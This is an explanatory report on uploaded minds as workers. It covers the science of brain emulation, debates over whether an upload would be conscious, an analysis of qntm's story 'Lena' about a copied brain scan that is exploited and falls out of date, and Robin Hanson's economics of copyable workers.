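# Uploaded minds as workers, and what happens to them when they fall out of date

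## What is an uploaded mind, and why would anyone put one to work?

An uploaded mind, or upload, is software that reproduces the workings of one person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. No upload exists. Neuroscientists use the name "whole brain emulation" for the method that might one day produce one, and many writers call the upload itself an emulation. Science fiction has used the idea for decades. Philosophers and economists have since taken up its questions about what happens when an employer can copy a skilled worker as easily as a file, and what becomes of the copies once their knowledge of the world is long out of date.

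In this report, the original is the biological person whose brain was scanned. The snapshot is the stored file of that person's mind at the moment of scanning, and it does not change in storage. An instance, or copy, is an upload started from a snapshot, and many can run at once. A fork is the new version that an operator saves after an instance has learned something.

### From a brain to a running program

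Anders Sandberg, a longtime Oxford University researcher, explains in Cision's *Can software suffer?* that uploading a mind would mean scanning a brain in detail, building a software model of its physiology, and running the model on suitable hardware. He adds that the running program must have essentially the same internal causal structure as the original brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out a roadmap for the field after a workshop in Oxford the year before. That roadmap is now a historical document, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) covers the same ground, dividing the work into stages.

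In the first stage, researchers record the activity of neurons in a living brain, using electrodes or fluorescent markers that brighten when a cell is active. They need these recordings because they cannot tell from a wiring map alone how the connected cells behave. To scan the brain, technicians then fix it chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section under an electron microscope. Software traces every nerve fibre from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. With present methods, scanning destroys the brain, so the original person would be dead before the copy was made.

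Next, modellers turn each neuron into equations. A common choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose voltage V follows

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R · I(t)

Here I is the current arriving from other cells, R is the cell's electrical resistance, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to its resting value, V_rest. When V reaches a threshold, the model neuron fires, sending a pulse to every cell it connects to, and V drops back. More detailed models track individual ion channels or divide the cell into compartments. The last stage is to give the emulation a body, real or virtual. The emulation receives simulated light, sound and touch and produces movement or speech, and its movement changes what it senses next. The connections between neurons must also change with experience, as they do in a living brain, for the emulation to learn.

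Sandberg's condition about causal structure separates an emulation from an imitation. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a diary. A language model trained on somebody's diary will pick up the author's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent a plausible answer, since a diary holds far less information than its author's brain. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none. The same goes for the skill an employer would be paying for, since little of what a good surgeon can do is ever written down.

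### What an operator can do with the result

An upload is a file and a program that runs it. Anyone who controls both can do things to the upload that nobody can do to a person. The examples here are invented.

- Copy: a hospital buys one snapshot of a surgeon and starts forty instances on Monday morning.
- Pause: an operator freezes an instance in the middle of a sentence on Friday and resumes it on Monday, and the instance finishes the sentence without noticing a gap.
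- Store: a power company keeps an engineer's snapshot for thirty years and starts it when her old reactor needs repair.
- Reset: a customer-service upload has turned sour by the afternoon, so the operator stops it and starts again from that morning's snapshot. Everything since then is lost.
- Speed up: a law firm runs an instance at a hundred times human speed and gets a long contract review back before lunch.
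- Slow down: the same firm has no work in August and runs the instance at a crawl to save on electricity.
- Edit: a programmer alters the model so that the instance no longer gets bored.

The time an upload experiences, called subjective time, equals clock time multiplied by its running speed. At a thousand times human speed, one day is about two years and nine months for the upload. At a thousandth of human speed, a year feels like less than nine hours. A fast upload may wait what feels like weeks for a human colleague to answer a question. In a talk that Gizmodo covered, Sandberg treated this as a matter of rights, asking whether an emulation should be entitled to live in real time so that it could deal properly with the society outside. He also worried about bootleg copies, about who would own a brain scan, and about a being with no privacy whose owner could erase it in an instant.

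Because an uploaded mind can be stored and reset, its death can differ from a human's. Human death irreversibly ends both experience and identity. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg imagines an emulation that risks its life, is destroyed, and is restored from a backup without the memories it made since. If the backup is recent, the upload loses only its latest memories. Sandberg remarks that this confuses many ethical systems.

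### Why employers would want one

A surgeon with ten years of training can work only one shift at a time, and her skills are lost to the hospital when she retires. A hospital that wants a second surgeon has to pay for another ten years of training. If a trained surgeon's mind could be uploaded and copied, each copy would have her skills without repeating the training. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) predicts that the economic impact of "copyable brains could be immense", in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias quoted when the paper was released.

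In an invented example, ten years of training costs $1 million in total, and running one instance costs $20,000 a year. These figures leave out the price of the scan for now.

| Invented figures | One copy | One million copies |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost per worker | $1,000,000 | $1 |
| Training time per worker | 10 years | about 5 minutes |
| Cost per worker in the first year | $1,020,000 | $20,001 |

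The first-year cost of each worker is T/N + R, where T is the cost of the training, N the number of copies and R the yearly cost of running one. As N grows, T/N approaches zero, leaving only the running cost. A hospital would have no reason to copy a merely adequate surgeon, since the best one in the country would cost no more per copy once N is large. Instead of keeping staff on hand for emergencies, it could start ten thousand copies on the night of an earthquake and stop them a week later. Training might also take less time, since ten subjective years would pass in about thirty-seven days at a hundred times human speed. Hanson has written a book on what all this would do to pay.

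The example only works if somebody wants a million workers with the same skill and the same blind spots. They all learned surgery as it was taught in the years before the scan, so they are a bargain only until that knowledge goes out of date.

### How far the science has got

Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse brain. Engineers have used large clusters of processors to run simulations that approach the human brain in size, but the simulated cells are much simplified and their wiring isn't copied from a real person, because no map of a person's wiring exists. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model or recording "whole brain" if it covers at least 90% of the animal's neurons. By that standard, no one has yet recorded a whole brain cell by cell in any species. Recordings of larval zebrafish come closest, at about 80%.

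| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded cell by cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, several times over | about half the neurons |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete | large parts of the brain, not every cell |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex | about 1% |
| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre of cortex | tiny samples from patients |

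That cubic millimetre of human brain is about 0.00007% of the whole. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked the tracing of 104 of them.

Most of the progress has been with the fruit fly, whose whole brain would fit inside a poppy seed. The FlyWire Consortium published a complete map of an adult female's brain in 2024. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports that in June 2026, labs led from Harvard and Princeton added the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord. The newest map, from September 2026, contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour to reconstruct, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

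Philip Shiu and colleagues built the best-known model on the FlyWire map in 2024, using the simple integrate-and-fire neuron described above and a single adjustable number that scaled the strength of every synapse. They set that number so that activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would drive a known feeding neuron about as strongly as it should. When they compared the model with experiments on feeding and grooming, 91% of its 164 predictions were correct. This is a striking result for such a crude model, and it suggests that the wiring alone accounts for much of the behaviour in a fly. But the model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and it leaves out nearly all of the chemical signalling that makes a hungry fly act differently from a fed one. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, notes that a wiring map cannot supply the true strength of each synapse,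 its delay, or the electrical properties of each cell. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same values.

In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual fly body and released a video in which the fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust from its antennae, walks on and eats. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, then announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the demonstration. Virtual dust or sugar activates the matching sensory neurons, the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the program reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body. Separate controllers use those readings to move the legs.

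The controllers are the problem because engineers had already trained them to walk like a fly, so the brain model only has to pick "forward", "turn" or "groom". Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a script of three rules (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) could replace the connectome and the video would look much the same. Eon's engineers concede that learning, hormones and internal state are largely missing and that they chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. In his defence, Andregg told The Verge that uploading comes in levels. Perhaps it does, but then Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon worked on it, and the word "upload" no longer distinguishes anything. Carboncopies, a brain emulation foundation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and tests.

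The September map set off another round of videos, in which hobbyists showed fly brains playing Doom and Beat Saber, a rhythm game. Mineault checked the ones whose code he could find and judged that most do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly, for instance, had been overtrained on one track and made little use of what it saw. He does think the nerve cord matters, because it finally gives modellers the wiring between the brain and the legs.

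For larger brains, the obstacle is data. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the short summary of that year's report, suggests that emulations of animals with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at the low end. Mammals would cost far more. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million to image a mouse brain and a further $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. The price per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first roundworm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 each, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The summary's trend line reaches $1 a neuron by 2030, which would still put one person at near $100 billion. Spread over the million copies in the invented example, that is $100,000 a worker, so even this price would not rule out the business.

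Money would not solve the recording problem, though. Light scatters in deep tissue, and Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record every neuron in a mammal's brain at once. Modellers would instead have to work out how each cell behaves from its shape, connections and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably. The Allen Institute, one of whose scientists worked on the report, says human emulation is "likely a few decades away", but that estimate is tentative because it depends on this unsolved step. The field is also very small. By the report's estimate, fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, and one of them, Shiu, created the fly model, co-wrote the report that assesses it and belongs to the team behind Eon's fly.

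### Would the upload be somebody?

If uploads felt nothing, a million copied surgeons would raise few questions beyond those about jobs. Most writers on the subject, however, treat an upload as a person. They argue that something is a mind because of how its parts interact, whatever they are made of. On this view, a faithful emulation has a mind like the original's because it has, by definition, the same pattern of cause and effect as the brain it copies.

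The second step follows from the definition, so the argument depends on the first. The philosopher David Chalmers supports the first step with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that respond exactly as the old cells did. Her behaviour never changes, and she never reports that anything has faded. If her experience is gone by the end, it either vanished when one particular neuron was replaced or faded gradually while she sincerely went on describing it in full, and Chalmers finds both hard to believe.

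The case for an upload's moral standing needs one more premise. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that two beings can deserve different treatment only if they differ in some relevant way, and that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant. An upload has the original's memories, attachments and fears, so on this view being made of silicon instead of cells would not in itself justify treating it differently. This argument does not answer someone who denies that the upload has any psychology.

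Some philosophers and neuroscientists deny that an uploaded mind would be conscious. John Searle held that consciousness is a biological product of brains, as digestion is of stomachs, and that a simulated fire burns nothing down. The usual reply is that a simulated calculator really adds, so the dispute is over whether a mind is more like fire or addition. Others tie feeling to a living body that must keep itself going. They argue that hunger matters to an animal because it can starve, and that a program receiving a hunger signal has nothing comparable at stake. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory of consciousness leads to a more awkward objection for supporters of uploading, because it shares their premise that causal structure is what counts but applies it to the hardware. The chips of an ordinary computer do not act on one another as neurons do, whatever program they run, so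 on this theory a perfect emulation on such a machine would have almost no experience.

Asking the upload whether it is conscious would not help settle the question. The original would insist that she was conscious, so a faithful copy will insist on the same thing whether or not it is conscious.

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals. When we don't know whether an emulation can feel, we should assume that it could have the same mental properties as the animal it copies, and treat it accordingly. A laboratory that wanted to try out surgery on an emulated mouse would first block its pain signals, as it would use an anaesthetic on a real one. Sandberg's rule is the safer one because taking this precaution for a mouse that feels nothing wastes only a little effort, while wrongly assuming that a mouse feels nothing could mean torturing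 it, perhaps in thousands of copies.

The same multiplication also counts against the rule, because protecting a million human uploads that turned out to feel nothing would use resources that could have gone to living people. It is also unclear how good a copy has to be before the rule applies. When the fly videos spread in September, someone on Reddit worried that people were torturing a virtual fly, and Mineault answered flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He is probably right about today's models, which do not learn and are mostly inactive until they receive a signal. A human emulation that could hold down a job would be a far stronger candidate for consciousness.

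If such a worker does have feelings, the work itself could harm her, because an employer who can pause, reset and copy her has a power over her that no employer has ever had. This would be true even if her snapshot had been made the day before. She could also be harmed by going out of date, which would trouble an upload even if she had never worked. A snapshot stays the same while language, law and tools change around it, a gap that the writer qntm named context drift in his story "Lena". A business built on copying combines the two problems. If it runs a million copies of a surgeon and their skills become outdated, the cheapest remedy is to train one new surgeon and copy her instead, which leaves a million people with out-of-date knowledge and nothing to do.

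## What happens to the uploaded worker in qntm's "Lena"?

"Lena" is a short story in the form of an encyclopedia article. Sam Hughes, a British software engineer who writes fiction as qntm, published it on his website in 2021. The article's subject is MMAcevedo, the first snapshot of a human brain that anyone managed to run, and its fictional editors describe it much as they would laboratory equipment. The story has no scenes or dialogue, so the reader has to infer from remarks about file sizes and duty cycles that the snapshot is of a young man called Miguel Acevedo, who wakes up in a good mood every time somebody starts the file.

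### From celebrity to standard equipment

Researchers at the University of New Mexico scan Acevedo, a neurology graduate of about twenty-one, on 1 August 2031. Unlike the real methods available today, theirs leaves him alive. Earlier snapshots of living brains built up errors as soon as they ran, and crashed. The upload, MMAcevedo, first runs on 10 August, at 8.3% of human speed. A fault in the simulated sense of touch causes him extreme discomfort, and the team shuts him down at his request after 7 minutes and 15 seconds of subjective time, or nearly an hour and a half of real time. Two weeks later the upload and the original appear together at a press conference. *Time* makes them joint Persons of the Year.

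Between 2031 and 2049, other laboratories receive more than eighty copies of MMAcevedo, each with permission from Acevedo or, from 2043, from a legal body he founded to manage the rights. Other people's scans come with fewer conditions, in some cases because the subject never agreed to be scanned, so demand for MMAcevedo falls in the 2040s. In 2049 it comes out that people have been widely sharing MMAcevedo, and experimenting on it, without his permission. His attempts to stop them backfire. American courts rule that he has no right to control how others use the image of his brain, and MMAcevedo becomes the most copied brain image in the world.

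Towards the end of Acevedo's life, when operators can run uploads in banks of millions at a hundred times human speed, he calls being uploaded the greatest mistake he ever made and says he wants every copy deleted. He dies in 2073. The editors estimate that copies of him have lived more than 152 billion subjective years, or about ten times that counting illegal, modified versions. The eight billion or so people alive today would together take about nineteen years to live 152 billion years.

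The editors don't date their article, but they put the number of instances running at any moment at between 6.5 and 10 million. Ten million instances running at a hundred times human speed would live a billion subjective years per calendar year, so they would take 152 years to reach the total of 152 billion. Mercator (2023), in *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective*, places MMAcevedo's obsolescence after the 22nd century, which would fit, though qntm may just have wanted a very large number.

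### How operators get him to work

Most uploads in the story start up disoriented and soon panic. By the time they were scanned, everyone had heard what happens to uploads. Operators deal with this by putting each new instance through standard procedures, which takes computing time. The procedures are called red-washing, blue-washing and the Objective Statement Protocols, and qntm doesn't explain any of them.

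MMAcevedo needs none of this. Acevedo was scanned before there was an upload industry, before the scandals and court cases that the editors mention in passing, and he hadn't read the science fiction that might have warned him. So he wakes up excited. He asks how long it has been, guesses which experiment he is in, and wants to talk to his original. The editors give his duty cycle as 99.4% on suitable work, which few other uploads match. If the other 0.6% is the time it takes to settle him in, that is less than two and a half hours in a run of 400 subjective hours. The editors call him "he" when they describe this cheerful awakening, but switch to "it" when they discuss how best to put him to work.

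The best way is to lie to him about the date. Experimenters began testing different dates in the mid-2030s and found the following.

| Date the operator gives | How the upload reacts |
|---|---|
| 2031 or 2032 | suspicion, because the simulation is too good for that year |
| April to June 2033 | cooperation |
| 2040s or later | difficult questions about politics and society |
| 2100 or later | disbelief or alarm |

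In 2033 the technology could plausibly have improved since his scan, but the world would not have changed enough to need explaining. He also correctly believes that 2033 is a busy time in brain emulation research, so he expects to have work to do. He notices that the original Acevedo hasn't come to see him. The operators' explanation appeals to him as a scientist. They tell him that Acevedo is overworked because the research has gone so well, and that he has never missed a session before.

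Some jobs require an instance to know the true year. For those, operators prepare a short, largely fictional history of the world and a fictional life of Acevedo. The fictional Acevedo is alive, well and enjoying his retirement, because an instance that learns of the original's death becomes dismayed, withdrawn and reluctant to keep working.

Resetting lets operators refine a lie like this. An employee who catches his employer in a lie remembers it and tells his colleagues, but each instance of MMAcevedo hears the lie for the first time. An operator who gets a bad reaction to 2032 can stop the instance and try 2033 on the next one, as often as necessary. The experiments began well before 2049, while Acevedo or his organisation was still approving every official copy, so the first people to lie to his uploads may well have had his permission to run them.

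### Two weeks of work

Operators give MMAcevedo menial jobs as well as skilled ones. He examines images, drives vehicles and controls drones in warehouses, factories and kitchens. He is hesitant about this kind of work, but at first he does it very well. The quality drops within 200 to 300 subjective hours, and within another 100 he is in open revolt. These figures assume a work ratio of 0.33, equivalent to an eight-hour day.

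The hours of work that an operator gets are the subjective hours multiplied by the work ratio. At a hundred times human speed:

| | Subjective hours since starting | Hours of work done | Hours on the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality drops | 200–300 | about 66–99 | 2–3 |
| Revolt begins | 300–400 | about 99–132 | 3–4 |

The upload experiences 300 to 400 hours, about six weeks of eight-hour days without a day off, while only three to four hours pass for the operator. Keeping one job filled around the clock for a year would therefore take between 2,200 and 2,900 instances, and each could start out believing that it was the spring of 2033 and that he had only just arrived.

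An operator could let him rest instead, but a two-week holiday at that speed would occupy the computer for more than three hours, about as long as the instance's whole working life, and he might not be willing to work afterwards. A fresh instance is willing within a couple of subjective hours, so even an operator who bears him no ill will has a practical reason to replace him when he tires.

MMAcevedo is a poor menial worker by industry standards. Uploads made specially for such jobs work at least twelve hours a day (a ratio of 0.50 or higher) and stay docile for thousands of hours. At that ratio, an upload that lasted 3,000 subjective hours would do 1,500 hours of work in 30 hours of real time. MMAcevedo also demands more virtual comforts than most uploads, which the editors attribute to his privileged background. He is better at open-ended analysis. Operators have him study businesses,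 finances and media and write reports on them, but this work requires him to understand the world he is living in.

### Context drift

Restarting from the snapshot gets rid of the tiredness that builds up in an instance. But the snapshot itself becomes more outdated over time, and restarting can't fix that because every new instance's knowledge ends in August 2031. The editors call this problem context drift, meaning that an upload works less well because it doesn't understand how technology, society and politics have changed since its scan. They have seen the same decline in other uploads made after MMAcevedo.

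MMAcevedo falls out of date in stages. From the early 2060s, about thirty years after the scan, his analysis becomes measurably weaker, until it is worse than that of more recent uploads. The largest gap in his knowledge is the upload industry, which did not exist when he was scanned. If an investor in 2065 asked him to assess a haulage company, to invent an example, he could read the accounts but would have no intuition for a business whose drivers are uploads that somebody restarts every few hours.

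By 2075 his English and Spanish are also slightly old-fashioned. He can still follow modern speakers, but hesitantly, and they often have to reword or clarify their instructions. The editors expect both languages to keep changing until he is useless for any job that can't be explained in pictures. Real languages and skills might not go out of date that quickly, but the order is plausible, since a person's knowledge of how a society works can become outdated long before their grammar does.

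MMAcevedo's ignorance of the present also makes him easy to employ. A person scanned in 2060 knows how the economy of 2060 uses uploads, so she panics when she wakes up as one. Operators have to force informed uploads like her to work, while MMAcevedo works willingly. Bringing him up to date would mean teaching him about the industry that runs him, which would give him the same reasons to panic.

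Language drift should also make the lie about the date harder to keep up, because someone who gives instructions in the English of 2075 will have trouble passing for a colleague from 2033. The editors don't seem worried, and expect their fictional accounts of history and of Acevedo's life to keep working for as long as he is usable at all.

### Why nobody simply retrains him

Operators in the story have taught forks of MMAcevedo to speak nearly every living language and several dead ones. A Chinese-speaking fork, for example, is called MMAcevedo-Zh-Hans. These forks have little practical use because learning a language takes subjective years of study inside a simulation, which leaves most of them exhausted or rebellious. They are also expensive to license, while the original snapshot is free.

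A fork keeps everything, so the operator can't save an instance that speaks Chinese without also saving the years it spent learning in a simulated classroom. The teaching may take only a week or two of real time, but the student experiences it as years. MMAcevedo's health also limits how long he can work. Under heavier workloads, he develops serious mental illnesses within one or two subjective years. With ideal care, he lasts until dementia sets in at 59, which leaves about 38 years for all his learning and work. The longest-lived instance reached a subjective age of 145.

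It might be possible to keep the Chinese and delete the memory of the lessons, since the story includes compressed versions of MMAcevedo that lack most or all of Acevedo's memories. The story doesn't settle whether this would work. The tiredness may not be stored in the same place as the memories, or removing one may damage the other.

A simpler version of the objection concerns the other uploads, the ones that wake up terrified. Their operators could put one instance through the cooperation procedures, save it once it was calm, and start every later copy from there. This would make little difference for MMAcevedo, who needs so little preparation, but it would probably make a large difference for the rest. Readers have taken this as a sign that qntm designed the technology to suit a parable, not as a forecast. It also makes the story's industry harder to treat as a working model.

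Despite these failures, people still use MMAcevedo for jobs of every kind. Industry regards him as obsolete because of his skills, his demands and his age, but he costs nothing, is pleasant to deal with and behaves in ways that everyone understands. Switching to a newly trained worker would mean paying for a new scan, and a free one who is somewhat out of date may be good enough. Researchers also run him a great deal, and more and more of them are historians and linguists. They presumably value him because he is out of date, since they can question someone who grew up in the 2010s and 2020s and speaks exactly as people did in 2031.

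### The picture in the title, and Henrietta Lacks

The title "Lena" refers to a photograph that engineers used for decades to test image-processing software. No character in the story has that name. In 1973, Alexander Sawchuk and his colleagues at the University of Southern California needed a picture of a face for a conference paper, and somebody had the November 1972 issue of *Playboy*. They scanned the top of the centrefold, cropping it at the model's shoulders. The model was Lena Forsén, a Swedish woman then named Lena Sjööblom. The magazine had spelled her first name "Lenna" to help Americans pronounce it.

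The picture was a good test of compression and filtering because, according to the *lenna* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, it contains feathers, shadows and surfaces that are smooth but not flat. Once enough people had published results with it, newcomers had to use it too if they wanted to compare their own. It appeared on the cover of the journal *Optical Engineering* in July 1991, which brought it to *Playboy*'s attention. According to the glossary, Forsén knew nothing about any of this for a quarter of a century, until she met her admirers at a conference in 1997. In the documentary *Losing Lena* (2019), she said that she had retired from modelling long ago and that it was time she retired from tech as well. In April 2024, the IEEE Computer Society, a large professional body, stopped accepting new papers containing the picture.

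The story follows this history closely. The first line introduces MMAcevedo as "the standard test brain image", and the editors file the article under "Test items". Engineers in the story use him to develop brain compression, as real engineers used Forsén's face to develop image compression. They losslessly shrink his file from 974.3 pebibytes to 6.75 tebibytes, a factor of nearly 150,000. Like her picture, he stays popular because everybody already knows how he behaves.

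The author has also acknowledged a debt to the story of Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman treated for cervical cancer at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore in 1951. Doctors took cells from her tumour without asking her and gave them to a researcher, who found that they kept dividing indefinitely. Lacks died that October. Her cells, known as HeLa, became the first immortal human cell line, and laboratories worldwide have used them ever since, including to develop the polio vaccine. Her family did not find out until the 1970s. In "Lena", some people call MMAcevedo the "first immortal", and others see him as a warning against immortality.

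The three differ in what they agreed to. Lacks never agreed to any research use of her cells. Forsén agreed to a magazine photograph, which engineers then used for something else. Acevedo agreed to the scan and approved the official copies for eighteen years, but this didn't help him once he lost control of the file. They also differ in who gets hurt. Photographs and cells in a dish feel nothing, so any harm fell on Forsén, Lacks and Lacks's family. In "Lena", the harm falls on both the original and each of the copies, who can't ask to retire as Forsén did when she spoke to a film crew.

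### Is the story about uploading?

In his January 2022 essay "'Lena' isn't about uploading", qntm argues that the story disturbs people because of an appetite they already have, rather than the question of whether an upload is human or ought to have rights. In the world of "Lena", he writes, a business has the humanity of its workforce "abstracted away behind an API", the interface through which one program sends requests to another. The owner no longer has to think about pensions, healthcare, weekends, bathroom breaks or even wages. His present-day example is Uber, whose drivers in practice work for an algorithm, which works for the executives.

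In The Browser's *QNTM on memes, anti-memes, and knowledge that doesn't want to be shared*, an interview about one of his novels, qntm describes things people need to know but deliberately shut out of their minds until the problem is too bad to ignore. The prose of "Lena" could be an example of this. The terms "workload", "duty cycle" and "red motivation" let the editors write about coercion without picturing a person.

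The Uber comparison works well for how little the people at the top see of the people at the bottom, but much less well for how trapped the workers are. A driver who hates the job can stop, and if Uber closed tomorrow, many drivers would have to take work they like less. Drivers can still be exploited, because choosing the best of several bad jobs doesn't protect them, and companies like Uber have used contractor status to get around minimum wage laws. But MMAcevedo can't leave, organise or even remember last week.

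Readers had mostly discussed the technology. In *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), a thread about the essay on the forum MetaFilter, one commenter pointed out that the site's earlier discussion of "Lena" had barely touched on the present. Several people admitted that they had missed the point. Another summed up the author's side: "The uploading is far-fetched. The inhumanity is not." The novelist Charles Stross said that he gets fan mail from people who take his *Accelerando* for a utopia, although 99.9% of humanity is extinct by the end. Someone else objected that fiction which seriously speculates about future problems is worth having too. The author thinks that readers are entitled to an opinion about what a story is about, and that he is too.

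I think the objector has a point, and it applies to "Lena" itself.

Resets, false dates and context drift have no close counterpart in the gig economy. A driver who is worn out on Friday remembers why and can warn other drivers, and his knowledge doesn't stop at the year he was hired. Those parts of the story follow from a single assumption, that an operator can copy a mind and restart it, and qntm works them out in enough detail for a reader to make calculations from them. If anyone ever builds an upload, they will be worth rereading as practical warnings. The literal reading leaves some things unexplained, though, such as why nobody saves the calm instances and why a society this advanced would need a human mind to drive a warehouse drone.

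Mercator offers another reading, comparing brain images as tools with language models and image generators. The closest similarity is context drift, because a language model's built-in knowledge also stops at a certain date and becomes less useful as the world changes. This similarity isn't evidence that a language model feels anything, whereas the force of "Lena" depends on Acevedo being a person.

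qntm later wrote a sequel, "Driver", and collected both stories in *Valuable Humans in Transit and Other Stories*. Readers have taken "Driver", like "Lena", as a commentary on how capitalism strips workers of their humanity. The AI researcher Richard Ngo borrowed MMAcevedo for his story "Masterpiece" (2024), which is the announcement of an art competition with a deadline in March 2057. Contestants alter the snapshot's mind and submit the result. One past prizewinner is MMAvocado, a copy convinced that he is a talking avocado and horrified by it.

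Ngo's organisers are as bland as qntm's editors. They no longer consider extreme pain or pleasure original. They reject copies built for office work, which they find dull, and ban anyone who enters a copy designed to argue against the art form, which they consider hypocritical and a waste of the judges' time. Contestants must obey the laws against red motivation, but the organisers add that no artist has ever been prosecuted over an entry. Context drift doesn't trouble them, because the artists want everyone to start from the same canvas and don't mind how old it is.

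## What would wages and careers be like if workers could be copied?

MMAcevedo works for nothing because he lost control of his file. But Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since the 1990s that even if uploads owned themselves, chose their jobs and charged for their time, their wages would fall almost to the cost of the computers they run on. Only a few uploads would need to be willing to make another copy whenever a copy could earn enough to cover its costs.

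Hanson made the argument in a magazine essay, *If Uploads Come First* (1994), and expanded it into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018). He uses "em" to mean a brain emulation that takes part in an economy. He assumes that ems arrive before anyone can write software as capable as a person, that operators can copy ems and change their speed but can alter their minds only slightly, and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. He then applies ordinary economics and social science to see what follows. Fitch notes in an interview with Hanson, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand.

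### Why wages fall

In 1994, Hanson imagined a contract lawyer who has become an upload. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start with only her skills. She doesn't mind whether there are more people like her, so she asks only whether the copy's life would be worth living. She decides it would be if the copy's wages covered some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy needs no gift, because she can borrow the price of her computer and repay it from her earnings. The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Each new lawyer lowers the wage a little, and the copying stops when the wage reaches her minimum.

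Suppose a country has 100,000 human contract lawyers who each earn $160,000 a year, and the hardware, power and cooling for one em cost $20,000 a year. Suppose also that the wage halves every time the number of lawyers doubles, because clients have the most valuable contracts drawn up first.

| Lawyers at work | Yearly wage | Left over after hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $160,000 | $140,000 |
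| 200,000 | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| 400,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| 640,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| about 762,000 | $21,000 | $1,000 |
| 800,000 | $20,000 | nothing |

If the lawyer wants $5,000 a year for a pleasant virtual flat and some time off, she stops copying when there are 640,000 lawyers. But a rival content with $1,000 keeps copying until there are about 762,000, and the wage drops to $21,000. Copies of the first lawyer can no longer afford the life they want and start to leave the trade. The human lawyers, who need food and houses, left long before. Clients still spend $16 billion a year but get more than seven times as many lawyers as at the start, most of them copies of one woman.

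Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth would keep most people close to subsistence. An article on Econlib, an economics website, calls his model a colossal failure for biological humans, but says it will finally apply once minds can be copied like software. A reader, Bill Woolsey, questioned this in a comment. People have sexual desires that lead to children, but ems have no such drive to copy themselves, so he didn't see why they would want as many ems as possible. On Hanson's account, most of them don't have to. Refusing to be copied protects wages only if everybody refuses. If 999 lawyers out of a thousand refuse and one accepts, her copies will fill the profession, and they can start work at once instead of after twenty-five years of upbringing and school.

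Gizmodo reports Hanson's fuller formula, in which the wage for a job falls to

H + T/N + P

T/N is the training cost per copy, as in the surgeon example, and H is the cost of renting and running the hardware. P is the extra pay needed to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job. If training costs $1 million, T/N for the 762,000 lawyers is $1.31, so nearly all the pay above the hardware cost is P. If only one person's copies were good at contract law, they could agree to limit their numbers and keep their price up, as a software company charges far more for a program than it costs to copy.

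Hanson expects that by the time 1,000 people have had their brains scanned to compete for jobs, and engineers have found 1,000 useful ways to tweak an em's mind, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. With a $20,000 computer, a "subsistence" wage could therefore be as high as $80,000.

Hanson agrees that minimum wage laws or limits on copying could keep wages higher, but he thinks such limits would need strong global coordination and a lot of surveillance. Otherwise the copying would move to a country that allowed it or to a hidden computer.

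Biological people who own shares or land would grow rich from the em economy, while those with only a salary would be in trouble. In the simple growth model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines raise human wages at first by making people more productive at the jobs they still do. Eventually machines take over most jobs, and human wages can fall as fast as the price of computers. In 1994, Hanson advised politicians to tax uploads and compensate the people who lose out. He admits in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

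Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason and a persistent critic of his, reported on Econlib that the two of them had come to agree almost completely that intelligent machines would vastly outnumber humans and earn only enough to subsist. They disagree about how anyone would treat those machines.

### Clans, teams and careers

Hanson calls all the copies of one original a clan. He expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most of the wages, and everybody to know each clan by a single name, such as John. A client who has worked with one John knows roughly what to expect from the next. Clan members trust each other more than people now trust their families, so they borrow money, negotiate pay and answer for damages as a group. In his 1994 essay, Hanson says a lender might refuse an em a loan because another copy in its family had deliberately defaulted.

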